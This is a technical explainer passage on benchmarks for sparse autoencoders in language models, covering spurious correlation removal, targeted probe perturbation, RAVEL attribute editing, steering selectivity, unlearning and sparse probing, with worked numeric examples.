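Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into a metric. The better an SAE separates gender from profession, the more precisely one can remove gender, so the repaired classifier's accuracy can score the SAE. They also simplified the method to use a single SAE at the layer the classifier reads. On Pythia-70M, one TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59 to 90 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the original collection of ReLU SAEs.

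They replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. They gave it the five texts that activate a latent most strongly and the five tokens the latent promotes most, and it rated how closely the latent related to each concept from 0 to 4. Its agreement with hand-made labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Filtering latents with these ratings did not change the scores much, and the filtered and unfiltered scores correlated at 0.81.

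SAEBench therefore omits the judge and picks latents by their effect on a second classifier, trained to predict gender. This makes the metric fast, but it requires gender labels, which SHIFT did not need. SCR can show that an SAE has removable gender latents, but not that a person without labels would have found them.

Without a judge to filter the latents, the score doesn't require them to be interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE with random weights did relatively well on the unfiltered version of TPP. This SAE had about 9,000 active latents per input, while the model's activations have 2,304 entries.

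The biography task may also be easier than it looks. In the same workshop paper, ReLU SAEs on the embedding alone, where tokens do not yet have any context, raised profession accuracy from 59 to 86 per cent, so most of the gender cue in these texts could come from single words such as "she". Commenters on a LessWrong post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, discussed whether SHIFT does more than deleting gendered words would. One replied that SHIFT can expose a cue nobody had noticed, but called the evidence that it works more generally "very weak". A high SCR score on gender may also show only that the SAE has clean latents for a few words.

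### Why zeroing is stricter than steering

Steering means setting latents to chosen values, often far outside their normal range. Suppose a gender probe answers "woman" when its score is positive, and 30 latents each add 0.1 to its score on a woman's biography, for a total of 3.0. Zeroing ten of them leaves 2.0, so the probe still answers "woman". An experimenter could instead steer by setting one of the 30 to −10. If that latent's decoder direction has an overlap of 0.5 with the probe, it now contributes −5. The total falls to −2.1 and the answer flips, although the other 29 latents carry the same gender information as before.

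Zeroing a latent removes only what that latent was contributing, so it can't compensate for latents the experimenter has missed. This is why Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing for SCR and TPP.

Even so, neither metric requires complete removal, because accuracy depends only on the sign of the probe's score. In a male nurse's biography, gender shifts the biased classifier's score towards "professor", while profession shifts it towards "nurse". The classification becomes correct once gender has less effect than profession, even if some of gender's effect remains.

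### Spurious Correlation Removal

For professors and nurses, with gender as the cue to remove, SCR has four steps:

1. Train a biased probe on the activations of male professors and female nurses only.
2. Train a second probe to predict gender, and rank the SAE's latents by their effect on it.
3. Zero the top N latents in the test activations, adding the SAE's original reconstruction error back.
4. Give the edited activations to the biased probe and measure how well it tells professors from nurses on balanced biographies.

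The ranking in step 2 uses an attribution score. For latent i with value hᵢ and decoder direction wᵢ, and a gender probe with direction p, it is

attribution of i = (wᵢ · p) × (mean of hᵢ on women − mean of hᵢ on men).

Zeroing a latent lowers the probe's score by hᵢ(wᵢ · p), so the attribution is the amount by which zeroing it narrows the gap between the average scores of women and men. Latents for "she" and "he" both get positive attributions, because both factors are positive for "she" and negative for "he". A latent that is equally active on women and men gets an attribution of zero, however closely its direction matches the probe's. SCR takes the N latents with the largest absolute attributions.

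The final score compares three accuracies on the balanced set:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased probe gets 60 per cent of professions right before ablation and 70 per cent afterwards, and the oracle gets 95 per cent, the score is (0.70 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.29, so ablation has closed 29 per cent of the gap. If accuracy had instead fallen to 55 per cent, the score would be −0.14.

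Nearly all the room for improvement is on male nurses and female professors. They make up half of the balanced set, and any answer that is right about their gender is wrong about their profession. On the other half, which follows the training pattern, one answer is right for both. A probe's accuracies on gender and profession can therefore average at most 75 per cent, as the workshop paper points out. The biased classifiers that Marks and colleagues trained averaged 74.7 per cent for Pythia-70M and 74.8 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, so they made almost no mistakes on the half that follows the training pattern.

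Whether a probe relies more on gender or profession depends on the model and the training settings. Karvonen and colleagues found that their Pythia-70M probes relied mostly on gender and their Gemma-2-2B probes mostly on profession. For professors and nurses, the Gemma probe was 86 per cent accurate on profession and 64 per cent on gender. They therefore reversed the test for Gemma and ablated profession latents to improve gender classification. With the best SAE, gender accuracy rose to 83 per cent and profession accuracy fell to 65 per cent. The model alone does not determine which one a probe favours, since Marks and colleagues' classifier for the same model and professions had relied more on gender.

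A probe that relies almost entirely on one cue is of little use for the test. If it has barely learned profession, removing gender can't reveal much of what it learned about profession. On Gemma-2-2B, probes trained with large batches had gender accuracy below 55 per cent, while those trained with smaller batches relied on the two cues more evenly. In the workshop paper, each pair of classes also had to yield a biased probe with at least 60 per cent accuracy on both concepts.

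### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that occur in every combination, and few datasets have them. TPP needs only a dataset in which each text belongs to one of several classes. For each class, the experimenter trains a probe to distinguish its texts from a mixture of the others, then picks the N latents with the highest attributions to that probe. The attributions keep their sign because TPP is meant to find latents that contribute to the class.

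Next, the experimenter zeroes the latents chosen for class i and tests the probes of all the classes. If probe j had accuracy A_j before and has A_ij afterwards, the drop is D_ij = A_j − A_ij, and

TPP = mean of D_ij where i = j, minus mean of D_ij where i ≠ j.

Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with A_ij − A_j instead of the drop in accuracy. That difference is negative when accuracy falls, so a good SAE would score negatively. The definition above uses drops because their published scores are positive and Chanin describes the metric as a difference between drops.

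Take three professions whose probes start at accuracies of 0.95 (accountant), 0.96 (dentist) and 0.94 (filmmaker). Zeroing each profession's latents in turn might give these drops:

| Latents zeroed | Drop, accountant probe | Drop, dentist probe | Drop, filmmaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Dentist | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Filmmaker | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The diagonal entries average 0.233 and the six off-diagonal entries average 0.017, so TPP is 0.22. For example, the accountant probe's accuracy falls to 0.70 when its own latents are switched off and to 0.91 when the filmmaker latents are switched off.

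The score is the diagonal mean minus the off-diagonal mean, so it combines completeness and isolation in one number. An SAE with a diagonal mean of 0.05 and an off-diagonal mean of 0 scores 0.05 because the chosen latents hold too little of each class. An SAE with a diagonal mean of 0.30 and an off-diagonal mean of 0.25 also scores 0.05, but because the classes share latents. Reporting both means would distinguish these cases.

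Unlike SCR, TPP is not divided by the best possible result. If half of a probe's test texts belong to its class, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, so a probe that starts at 0.95 can lose only 0.45 before it does no better than guessing. A TPP of 0.40 is therefore close to the practical maximum.

### Data, probes and the number of latents

SAEBench runs both metrics on Bias in Bios and on Amazon product reviews:

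| | Bias in Bios | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts combined in SCR | Profession and gender | Product category and sentiment |
| SCR class pairs | Professor / nurse; architect / journalist; surgeon / psychologist; attorney / teacher | Software / electronics; books / CDs and vinyl; office products / pet supplies; toys and games / industrial and scientific |
| TPP classes | Accountant, architect, attorney, dentist, filmmaker | Electronics; musical instruments; toys and games; industrial and scientific; cell phones and accessories |

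The shared settings are 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens. The probes train for 20 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 16, with a learning rate of 0.001 and an L1 penalty of 0.001 on their weights.

Karvonen and colleagues give results for N of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500, and use 20 in their main comparisons because a person could still inspect that many latents. They report that the relative performance of SAE types stays consistent from 5 to 50 but not at 500. In the earlier workshop paper, they raised N until SAEs differed significantly, and found that larger models needed a larger N. Choosing N this way makes differences between SAEs visible, but doesn't show how many latents a concept ought to have. They call the best choice of N an open problem.

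The effect of N is easy to see on one SAE. Chanin scored an SAE with about 16,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and averaged five runs:

| N | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.132 | 0.215 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| TPP | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.400 |

SCR rises until N reaches 50 and then falls, probably because larger sets include latents that the intended concept depends on. TPP is still rising at N = 500. This SAE has about 125 active latents per token, so it isn't surprising that zeroing ten of them barely affects a probe for a profession.

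Chanin's audit gives N = 10 as the standard setting, while Karvonen and colleagues use 20. This SAE has an SCR of 0.287 at N = 10 and 0.363 at N = 20, so a score is hard to interpret without its N.

Chanin's account of the procedure also differs in other ways from that of Karvonen and colleagues. He says SCR chooses latents by the difference in mean activation, which is only one of the two factors in the attribution score. He says TPP uses four professions and probes trained on latents, whereas Karvonen and colleagues list five professions and train the probes on the model's activations.

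The selection rule could matter in principle. A latent with a mean difference of 4 and an overlap of 0.01 with the probe has an attribution of 0.04, while one with a difference of 1 and an overlap of 0.5 has an attribution of 0.5. Selecting by mean difference would rank the first latent higher, although zeroing it hardly affects the probe.

The two accounts are probably based on the same computation. Chanin ran the SAEBench evaluations on the 16,000-latent SAE and compared the results with the score files that Karvonen and colleagues published. The SCR and TPP scores agreed to within 0.012, except for SCR at N = 500, which differed by 0.042. The published files also contain scores for N = 2, which is missing from the range printed in the SAEBench paper. The close agreement supports a shared method, but it doesn't establish which account matches the code.

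### What a low score can mean

A low score at small N can mean that the concept is spread over many latents, or that it could be removed perfectly with just a few more. Only a sweep over N distinguishes these cases. A second Gemma Scope SAE in Chanin's audit, for the same layer but with about 65,000 latents, has an SCR of 0.174 at N = 10, far below the narrower SAE's 0.287. At N = 100 the two score about the same, at 0.364 and 0.347. The full sweep suggests that the wider SAE divides the cue among more latents, as expected from feature splitting, whereas the N = 10 score alone would suggest that it fails to isolate the cue.

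Poor selection of latents can also lower the score. SCR uses the gender probe to rank latents for ablation, then tests the effect on the biased probe. Both probes respond to gender, but they may weight its traces differently. For example, the gender probe might rely on pronouns and the biased probe on first names. The ablation could then remove most of the pronoun information but leave the first-name information in place.

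SCR can fail to detect a perfect separation because the biased probe keeps its threshold after latents are switched off. Suppose an SAE has a "female" latent that fires only for women and adds 3 to the probe's score, and a "nurse" latent that fires only for nurses and adds 2. In the training data, female nurses score 5 and male professors score 0, so the probe learns a constant of −2.5, which puts the threshold halfway between them. A positive total means "nurse". With the "female" latent switched off, every nurse scores −0.5 and is classified as a professor.

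| Biography | Score before ablation | Score with the "female" latent off |
|---|---|---|
| Male professor | −2.5 (right) | −2.5 (right) |
| Female professor | +0.5 (wrong) | −2.5 (right) |
| Male nurse | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |
| Female nurse | +2.5 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |

Accuracy is 50 per cent before and after ablation, so SCR is 0. However, the remaining score depends only on profession, and a constant of −1 would classify everyone correctly. Now suppose a second SAE has latents for both sides of each concept: "female" adds 1.5 and "male" subtracts 1.5, "nurse" adds 1 and "professor" subtracts 1, and the constant is 0. The scores before ablation are the same as in the table. Zeroing both gender latents leaves +1 for every nurse and −1 for every professor, so SCR is 1 for this SAE and 0 for the first, although both separate gender from profession completely.

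SHIFT has an optional retraining step that can correct such a threshold, but SCR, as Karvonen and colleagues describe it, does not. Applying the SCR formula to SHIFT's Gemma-2-2B results gives 0.30 after ablation alone and 1.00 after retraining, even though gender accuracy was already close to chance before retraining. Retraining also changes the probe's weights, so the threshold may not explain all of the difference.

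The model may not separate the concepts that the labels separate. If it was trained on text in which most nurses are women, it could have a single feature for something like "woman in a caring profession". A faithful SAE would give that feature one latent, and zeroing it would damage both gender and profession. The SAE would then get a lower SCR score for representing the model correctly. Some TPP classes probably have the same problem. Reviews of electronics and of cell phones both discuss batteries and chargers, so a perfect "battery" latent would contribute to both probes and raise the off-diagonal drops. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that both metrics depend on assumptions about what an SAE should learn.

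High scores also don't show that an ablation changes the language model's output. SCR and TPP use stored activations and never run the model on the edited ones, which is why they take only minutes per SAE. An ablation that improves the probe's accuracy could therefore leave the model's answers about a person's gender or profession unchanged.

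## Can one attribute be changed while the others stay fixed?

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an edit inside a language model can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. A city, for example, has a country, a continent and a language. Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL runs the language model on the edited activations and checks the text the model generates.

### From Tokyo to Paris

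Suppose an experimenter wants the model to place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. In the SAEBench version of RAVEL, this takes five steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a city" and encode the activation at the token "Tokyo" with the SAE.
2. Run the model on a prompt such as "Paris is in the country of" and encode the activation at "Paris".
3. Overwrite the latents chosen for "country" with their values from "Tokyo", and keep the other latents as they are.
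4. Decode the result, put it back into the residual stream at "Paris", and let the model complete the prompt.
5. Repeat the edit, with the same latents, on a prompt such as "People in Paris speak".

The edit works if the model answers "Japan" to the first prompt and "French" to the second. In an ideal SAE, the latents might look like this:

| Latent | Value on "Paris" | Value on "Tokyo" | Value after the edit |
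|---|---|---|---|
| In France | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| In Japan | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| French-speaking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Japanese-speaking | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Capital city | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The edit has to switch the "in France" latent off and the "in Japan" latent on. The same set of "country" latents has to work for every pair of cities, so it must also include latents for all the other countries.

Huang and colleagues call this operation an interchange intervention. Unlike steering, it sets a latent only to values that the latent takes on real inputs. The combination of values may still be new to the model, since its training text doesn't describe a French-speaking Paris in Japan.

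### Cause and isolation

RAVEL scores the two outcomes separately. For a target attribute A, such as "country":

cause = share of prompts about A on which the answer changes to the second entity's value

isolation = share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer keeps the first entity's value, averaged over the other attributes

disentanglement = (cause + isolation) / 2

Suppose the country changes as intended in 70 per cent of cases, while the continent stays the same in 60 per cent and the language in 80 per cent. The cause score is 0.70, the isolation score is (0.60 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.70, and the disentanglement score, which is the average of the two, is also 0.70. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a cause score of 0.698, an isolation score of 0.736 and, by the same formula, an overall score of 0.717 for one group of SAEs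 on Gemma-2-2B.

Averaging the cause and isolation scores makes weak results look better than they are. An edit that changes nothing has a cause score near 0 and an isolation score near 1, as long as the model answered correctly before the edit, so it averages about 0.5. An edit that changes every attribute also averages about 0.5. The useful part of the scale therefore starts near 0.5, and it helps to see the cause and isolation scores separately. Huang and colleagues found that using more dimensions for an attribute generally raised cause and lowered isolation.

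### Entities, attributes and the 0.87 reference

The original dataset covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations, with four to six attributes for each type. SAEBench uses two of these types, testing country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model's answers are most accurate, because an edit reveals little about a fact the model doesn't know.

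Some attributes are harder to separate than others. Huang and colleagues had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude in Llama2-7B with all five supervised methods they tried, but they could separate language from continent. The Paris example is therefore one of the harder cases.

Country and continent raise a different problem, because a city's country determines its continent. If the model computes the continent from the country in its later layers, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. RAVEL would count "Asia" as a failure of isolation, even if the SAE had a perfect set of latents for "country". Huang and colleagues accept that some attributes may not be fully separable in a model, in which case no method could score 1 on both parts.

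To see what score is achievable, Karvonen and colleagues ran a supervised method on the same task. It uses the correct answers to learn new directions in activation space, instead of relying on the SAE's latents, and it scored 0.87. A better method might score higher. If doing nothing scores 0.5, the SAEs with an overall score of 0.717 cover about 59 per cent of the distance from 0.5 to 0.87.

### The trained mask

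A RAVEL score depends on which latents the experimenter copies. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the latents and kept the latents with large enough weights. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained a mask on the edits, following Chaudhary and Geiger's *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024).

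The mask has one adjustable number, m, for each latent. During training, the edited value of a latent is a blend of its values on the two entities:

edited value = (1 − s) × value on "Paris" + s × value on "Tokyo", with s = σ(m/T)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The temperature T falls from 1 to 0.0001 during training. If m is 0.5, s is 0.62 at the start, and the "in Japan" latent in the table gets a value of 3.1. At the final temperature, s is practically 1 and the latent gets its full value of 5. If m is −0.5, s starts at 0.38 and ends at 0. Gradient descent can adjust the blend gradually, and by the end each latent is either copied or left alone.

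Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 others. In half of the training examples, the correct answer is the second entity's value, and in the other half it is the first entity's own value. This trains the mask to change the target attribute while leaving the others unchanged. When an entity's name has several tokens, they edit only the last one.

RAVEL also differs from SCR and TPP in not adding the reconstruction error back after the edit. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it back in RAVEL often lowered the disentanglement score by about 0.02, and also lowered the cause score. One likely reason is that the error at "Paris" contains information about Paris that the SAE failed to encode, so adding it back would pull the answer towards "France".

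They therefore leave the error out, so the model runs on an imperfect reconstruction. If the reconstruction loses the fact that people in Paris speak French, the isolation score falls even when the mask selects the right latents. A low RAVEL score can come from poor reconstruction as well as from mixed concepts.

### How much of the separation comes from the mask?

SAEs learn without labels, but the mask is trained using the correct answers. It might therefore select a group of latents that work together even though each one mixes two attributes.

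Suppose that adding a direction c to the activation for Paris moves the city to Japan, and adding a direction l changes its language to Japanese. An SAE uses three latents to represent this difference, all of them at 0 on "Paris":

| Latent | Decoder direction | Value on "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| A | c + l | 0.5 |
| B | c − l | 0.5 |
| C | l | 1 |

On "Tokyo", the three contributions add up to c + l, as they should. A mask that copies A and B adds 0.5(c + l) + 0.5(c − l) = c. The country changes, the language stays French, and the SAE gets a perfect score, although neither A nor B represents country alone. Copying only A would move both attributes halfway.

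An SAE is unlikely to learn exactly this arrangement, because two latents with directions c and l would be sparser. The mask also has to work on many pairs of entities, including pairs not used to train it, and side effects that cancel for Paris and Tokyo may not cancel for Cairo and Toronto. But partial cancellation could still raise the score. SCR and TPP fix the number of latents at N, but the published RAVEL settings don't limit how many the mask can copy, so a RAVEL score can be high even when a concept is spread over hundreds of latents.

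RAVEL misses some defects in SAEs, perhaps because its mask can copy several latents together. *C²R* (2026) describes a training penalty that reduces feature absorption and feature splitting in BatchTopK SAEs, but RAVEL scores were comparable with and without it. The mask can copy a general latent along with the specific latents that have absorbed part of it, so absorption need not affect the score. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some components frozen at random values can score close to fully trained ones, so the mask can also compensate for a poor dictionary.

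A trained mask is still worth using, because a poor rule for choosing latents can make a good SAE look bad. The original RAVEL comparison probably had this problem. On entities held out from training, an SAE for Llama2-7B scored 0.486 and a mask on plain neurons scored 0.522. But Huang and colleagues trained the neuron mask on interventions and chose the SAE's latents with a classifier, which finds latents that correlate with an attribute but may not control it. The SAE's lower score could therefore come from its latents, from how they were selected, or from both.

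### The same mask on latents and neurons

One way to account for the mask's contribution is to train the same kind of mask on the model's neurons (here, the individual entries of the activation vector). If the SAE has separated the attributes, its latents should score higher than the neurons.

Chaudhary and Geiger ran this comparison on GPT-2 small in 2024. They used 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model identified correctly when given five worked examples in the prompt. Pairing the cities gave 1,600 interventions on country and 1,600 on continent, and they used 70 per cent of these for training. They compared four public SAEs with an upper reference, distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns directions for a concept from the intended results of interventions.

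| Disentanglement score (%) | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE (ReLU) | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAEs (two, trained to preserve the model's output) | 54 and 59 | 52 and 57 | 44 and 44 | 39 and 40 |

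Only the OpenAI SAE did as well as the neurons, and no SAE came close to DAS. The DAS result shows that the model represents the two attributes in separate directions, so an SAE could in principle have found those directions.

The neuron scores probably reflect very little separation between country and continent. At layer 1, the country mask copied 89 per cent of the neurons and the continent mask copied 12 per cent. Copying nearly all the neurons changes the country, but it leaves the continent unchanged only if both cities are on the same continent. The continent mask copies so few that the country stays the same, and the continent matches the second city's only in those same cases. Accuracy was 46 and 48 per cent on the continent, and 96 and 97 per cent on the country. If about half of the pairs share a continent, a mask that can't separate the attributes at all would score roughly the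 same.

The OpenAI SAE shows the same pattern, with 51 and 49 per cent on the continent and 95 and 97 per cent on the country. At layer 1, its mask copied about 70 per cent of the active latents to change the country.

Some of the lower scores reflect poor reconstruction. Even with no edit, passing the layer-1 activations through the Bloom SAE preserved only about half of the model's knowledge of the cities, while the OpenAI SAE preserved 95 per cent. The study is also small, covering one old model and two attributes, one of which determines the other.

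Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, repeated the comparison on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with public SAEs for both. Their RAVEL task covers the country, continent and language of cities. In half of the prompts the edit should change the answer, and in the other half it should not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

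| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) |
| Mask on neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) |
| Mask on SAE latents | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) |
| Copying the whole activation | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) |

The SAE latents did about as well as neurons on continent and language but worse on country, where they did no better than copying the whole activation. On Llama-3.1-8B, latents averaged 3 or 4 points below neurons on all three attributes. Even DAS did poorly on country in both models, so the low country scores are only partly due to the SAEs.

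These comparisons are more informative than a RAVEL score alone because the neurons had the same kind of supervision as the SAE latents. The mask on SAE latents even has more numbers to adjust, since an SAE has many more latents than the activation has entries. The public SAEs in these tests gave little or no advantage over neurons for controlling one attribute at a time. An SAE can still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has labelled, which a supervised method such as DAS can't do.

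### Steering one latent at a time

To change one behaviour, people usually look for a single latent and steer with it. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects only the intended concept. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They then trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

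Concepts looked well separated in the SAEs by correlational measures. Most latents were informative about only one concept, although each concept was spread over several latents, and a sparse probe typically needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective. They thought that if it failed, it would be because a single latent was too weak to change its own concept.

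For each concept value, such as "past tense", they took the latent that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its maximum value. They added the reconstruction error back and used probes on the model's final layer to measure how far each concept had moved. Their selectivity score is

selectivity = change in the intended concept / sum of the changes in the other concepts

with all changes counted as positive. If steering the "past tense" latent moves tense by 2 units, voice by 4, domain by 3 and sentiment by 1, selectivity is 2 / 8 = 0.25.

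That was the average for ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data. TopK SAEs averaged 0.45 on the same model and 0.84 on Pythia-70M. Steering moved the intended concept but also many others. The denominator adds up several side effects, so a score can fall below 1 even when each one is smaller than the intended effect. Some latents scored much higher than average, so selective control was possible for some concepts.

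Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The combined effect almost exactly matched the sum, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case (1 would be exact agreement). The side effects therefore came from individual latents that each affected several concepts, not from interactions between latents. Additive effects make it easier to train a mask that selects latents whose side effects cancel, so an SAE could score well on RAVEL and still have few latents that can be steered alone without side effects.

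The test is harsh in that five times the maximum is far outside a latent's normal range, whereas RAVEL's interchange interventions avoid such values. The choice of latent may also matter. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and others, who found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are mostly not the ones that control it in the output. The results show that good correlational scores don't guarantee selective steering, but the sentences come from a narrow grammar with only four concepts, so we can't infer how often steering fails on ordinary text.

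### Unlearning a subject

SAEBench's unlearning score tests whether a model's knowledge of a whole subject can be removed while its other knowledge stays intact. It builds on *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), in which Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They found that setting the relevant latents to zero was ineffective and that the latents had to take negative values. Steering several latents at once removed more topics, but its side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method that retrains the model.

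To compute the score, Karvonen and colleagues compare how often each latent fires on biology texts and on Wikipedia text. They discard latents that fire too often on the Wikipedia text and, of the rest, take the 10 or 20 that fire most often on the biology texts. Whenever one of these latents fires, they replace its value with a fixed negative number between −25 and −200.

They then give the model two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on hazardous biology and one on unrelated subjects such as US history and geography. Both sets contain only questions that the unedited model answers correctly however the options are ordered, so accuracy starts at 1 on each. They try several settings, keep those where accuracy on the unrelated questions stays above 0.99, and take the lowest biology accuracy among them. A lower biology accuracy means a better score for the SAE.

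Like steering, this can work without finding all of the subject's latents. The score therefore measures whether an SAE can be used to suppress biology without much damage elsewhere, not whether it represents biology in a complete and separate set of latents.

The unlearning score distinguishes poorly between SAEs on small models because these models can't answer enough of the test questions. Gemma-2-2B did well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, so the result covers a single subject. The fewer unrelated questions a model can answer, the more each error lowers its accuracy. If it could answer 100 of them, one error would lower accuracy to 0.99 and disqualify the setting. ReLU SAEs did about as well as newer types on this metric, although they did worse on most of the others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest using larger models or writing unlearning tests with questions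 that small models can answer.

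## Does a concept have its own latent, and does that latent fire whenever it should?

SCR, TPP and RAVEL score groups of latents, but people who explore an SAE by hand usually interpret one latent at a time. They read the texts that activate it most, give it a name such as "French", and then treat it as a detector for French. Two SAEBench metrics check whether this is reliable. Sparse probing measures how well one latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept. The absorption score measures how much of a concept is represented by other latents instead of its own.

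### Sparse probing

To score an SAE on "the text is in French", Karvonen and colleagues take four steps:

1. Run each text through the model and the SAE, and average each latent's value over the tokens of the text.
2. For each latent, subtract its mean on the other texts from its mean on the French texts, and keep the k latents with the largest differences.
3. Train a logistic-regression probe on those k values.
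4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new texts.

They use k = 1, 2 and 5 and focus on k = 1, because a concept with a single latent is easiest for a person to interpret.

The benchmark has 35 such tasks from five datasets. They cover professions in Bias in Bios, product category and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of code from GitHub, and the topic of news articles. Each task is to separate one class from up to four others, using the same number and length of texts as in SCR and TPP. For code, Karvonen and colleagues skip the first 150 characters because many files begin with a licence notice.

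The rule in step 2 is quick but can pick the wrong latent. Suppose latent A is 20 on a fifth of the French texts and 0 everywhere else, while latent B is 2 on every French text and 0 elsewhere. The mean differences are 4 and 2, so the rule picks A. With equal numbers of French and other texts, A gives an accuracy of 0.60, while B would give 1.00. Karvonen and colleagues chose the rule because earlier work by Gurnee and others had found it about as good as more complex ones, so such cases are probably uncommon.

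For the Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Chanin reports an accuracy of 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five. Karvonen and colleagues report 0.65 from probing the model's neurons directly at that layer. A single latent is better than a neuron on average, but for many of these concepts it is far from a complete detector.

After its paper came out, SAEBench added a second version of its probing test, sae-probes, which follows work by Kantamneni and others and uses 113 datasets instead of five. It also sets the probe's L1 penalty separately for each dataset by cross-validation, which means trying several strengths on part of the training data and keeping the one that best predicts the held-out part. A strength that suits 4,000 product reviews may not suit a smaller dataset.

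On the same SAE, sae-probes gives 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five, a gain of 0.037, compared with 0.130 in the original version. The two versions therefore differ on how much one latent leaves out, and their scores are not interchangeable. Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he audited. It takes slightly longer to run, about five minutes per SAE instead of three, according to the *SAE Bench* project page on PyPI.

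### Why an accurate latent may still mix concepts

A probe with k = 1 only needs a threshold that separates the two classes in its dataset. Suppose a latent fires on both French and chemistry, and the dataset is parliamentary proceedings, which contain almost no chemistry. The latent would detect French almost perfectly in this test, but a researcher who then used it on scientific papers would misclassify English chemistry articles as French.

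The latent may also track a different concept that correlates with the label. Suppose women make up 90 per cent of the nurses in a set of biographies and half of the people in other professions. A latent that fires on all the women's biographies and no others detects 90 per cent of the nurses and correctly rejects half of the other people. With equal numbers of nurses and others, its accuracy as a "nurse" detector is 0.70, close to the average of 0.722 above, although it tracks only gender. SCR and TPP can detect this problem because they measure how ablating the latent affects other concepts.

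High accuracy also doesn't show completeness, since other latents may detect the concept just as well. Sparse probing is better at identifying a poor SAE than at confirming a good one. If the best single latents detect few of the tested concepts well, most of the tested concepts lack a latent of their own.

Averaging a latent's activations over a text also hides tokens where it should fire but doesn't. A "French" latent that never fires on the word "maison" would still have a high average on French texts, so the probe would not detect the failure. To find such failures, an experimenter has to know for every token whether the latent should fire.

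### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues met this requirement by using first-letter spelling. Every token made of English letters has a first letter, so each one has an exact label. Language models can name that letter reliably, which shows that they represent it. Spelling also provides the hierarchy that produces absorption, because being the token "short" always implies starting with S.

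Each prompt gives the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by the same phrase for a new word. Logistic-regression probes, one for each letter, are trained on the activations at the new word's token, with 80 per cent of the tokens used for training and the rest for testing.

They score detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall. For an "S" latent, precision is the share of its firings that fall on tokens starting with S, and recall is the share of those tokens on which it fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a latent with precision 0.95 and recall 0.70 has an F1 of 0.81.

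In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the best single latents never matched the probes on average. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to be precise but miss many tokens, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to catch most tokens but also fire on wrong ones. Average F1 peaked at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 varied by letter, though, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest available.

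Low recall does not prove absorption, because the latent's threshold might be too high. To establish absorption, Chanin and colleagues had to find the letter information in another latent, which required deciding which latents represent the letter.

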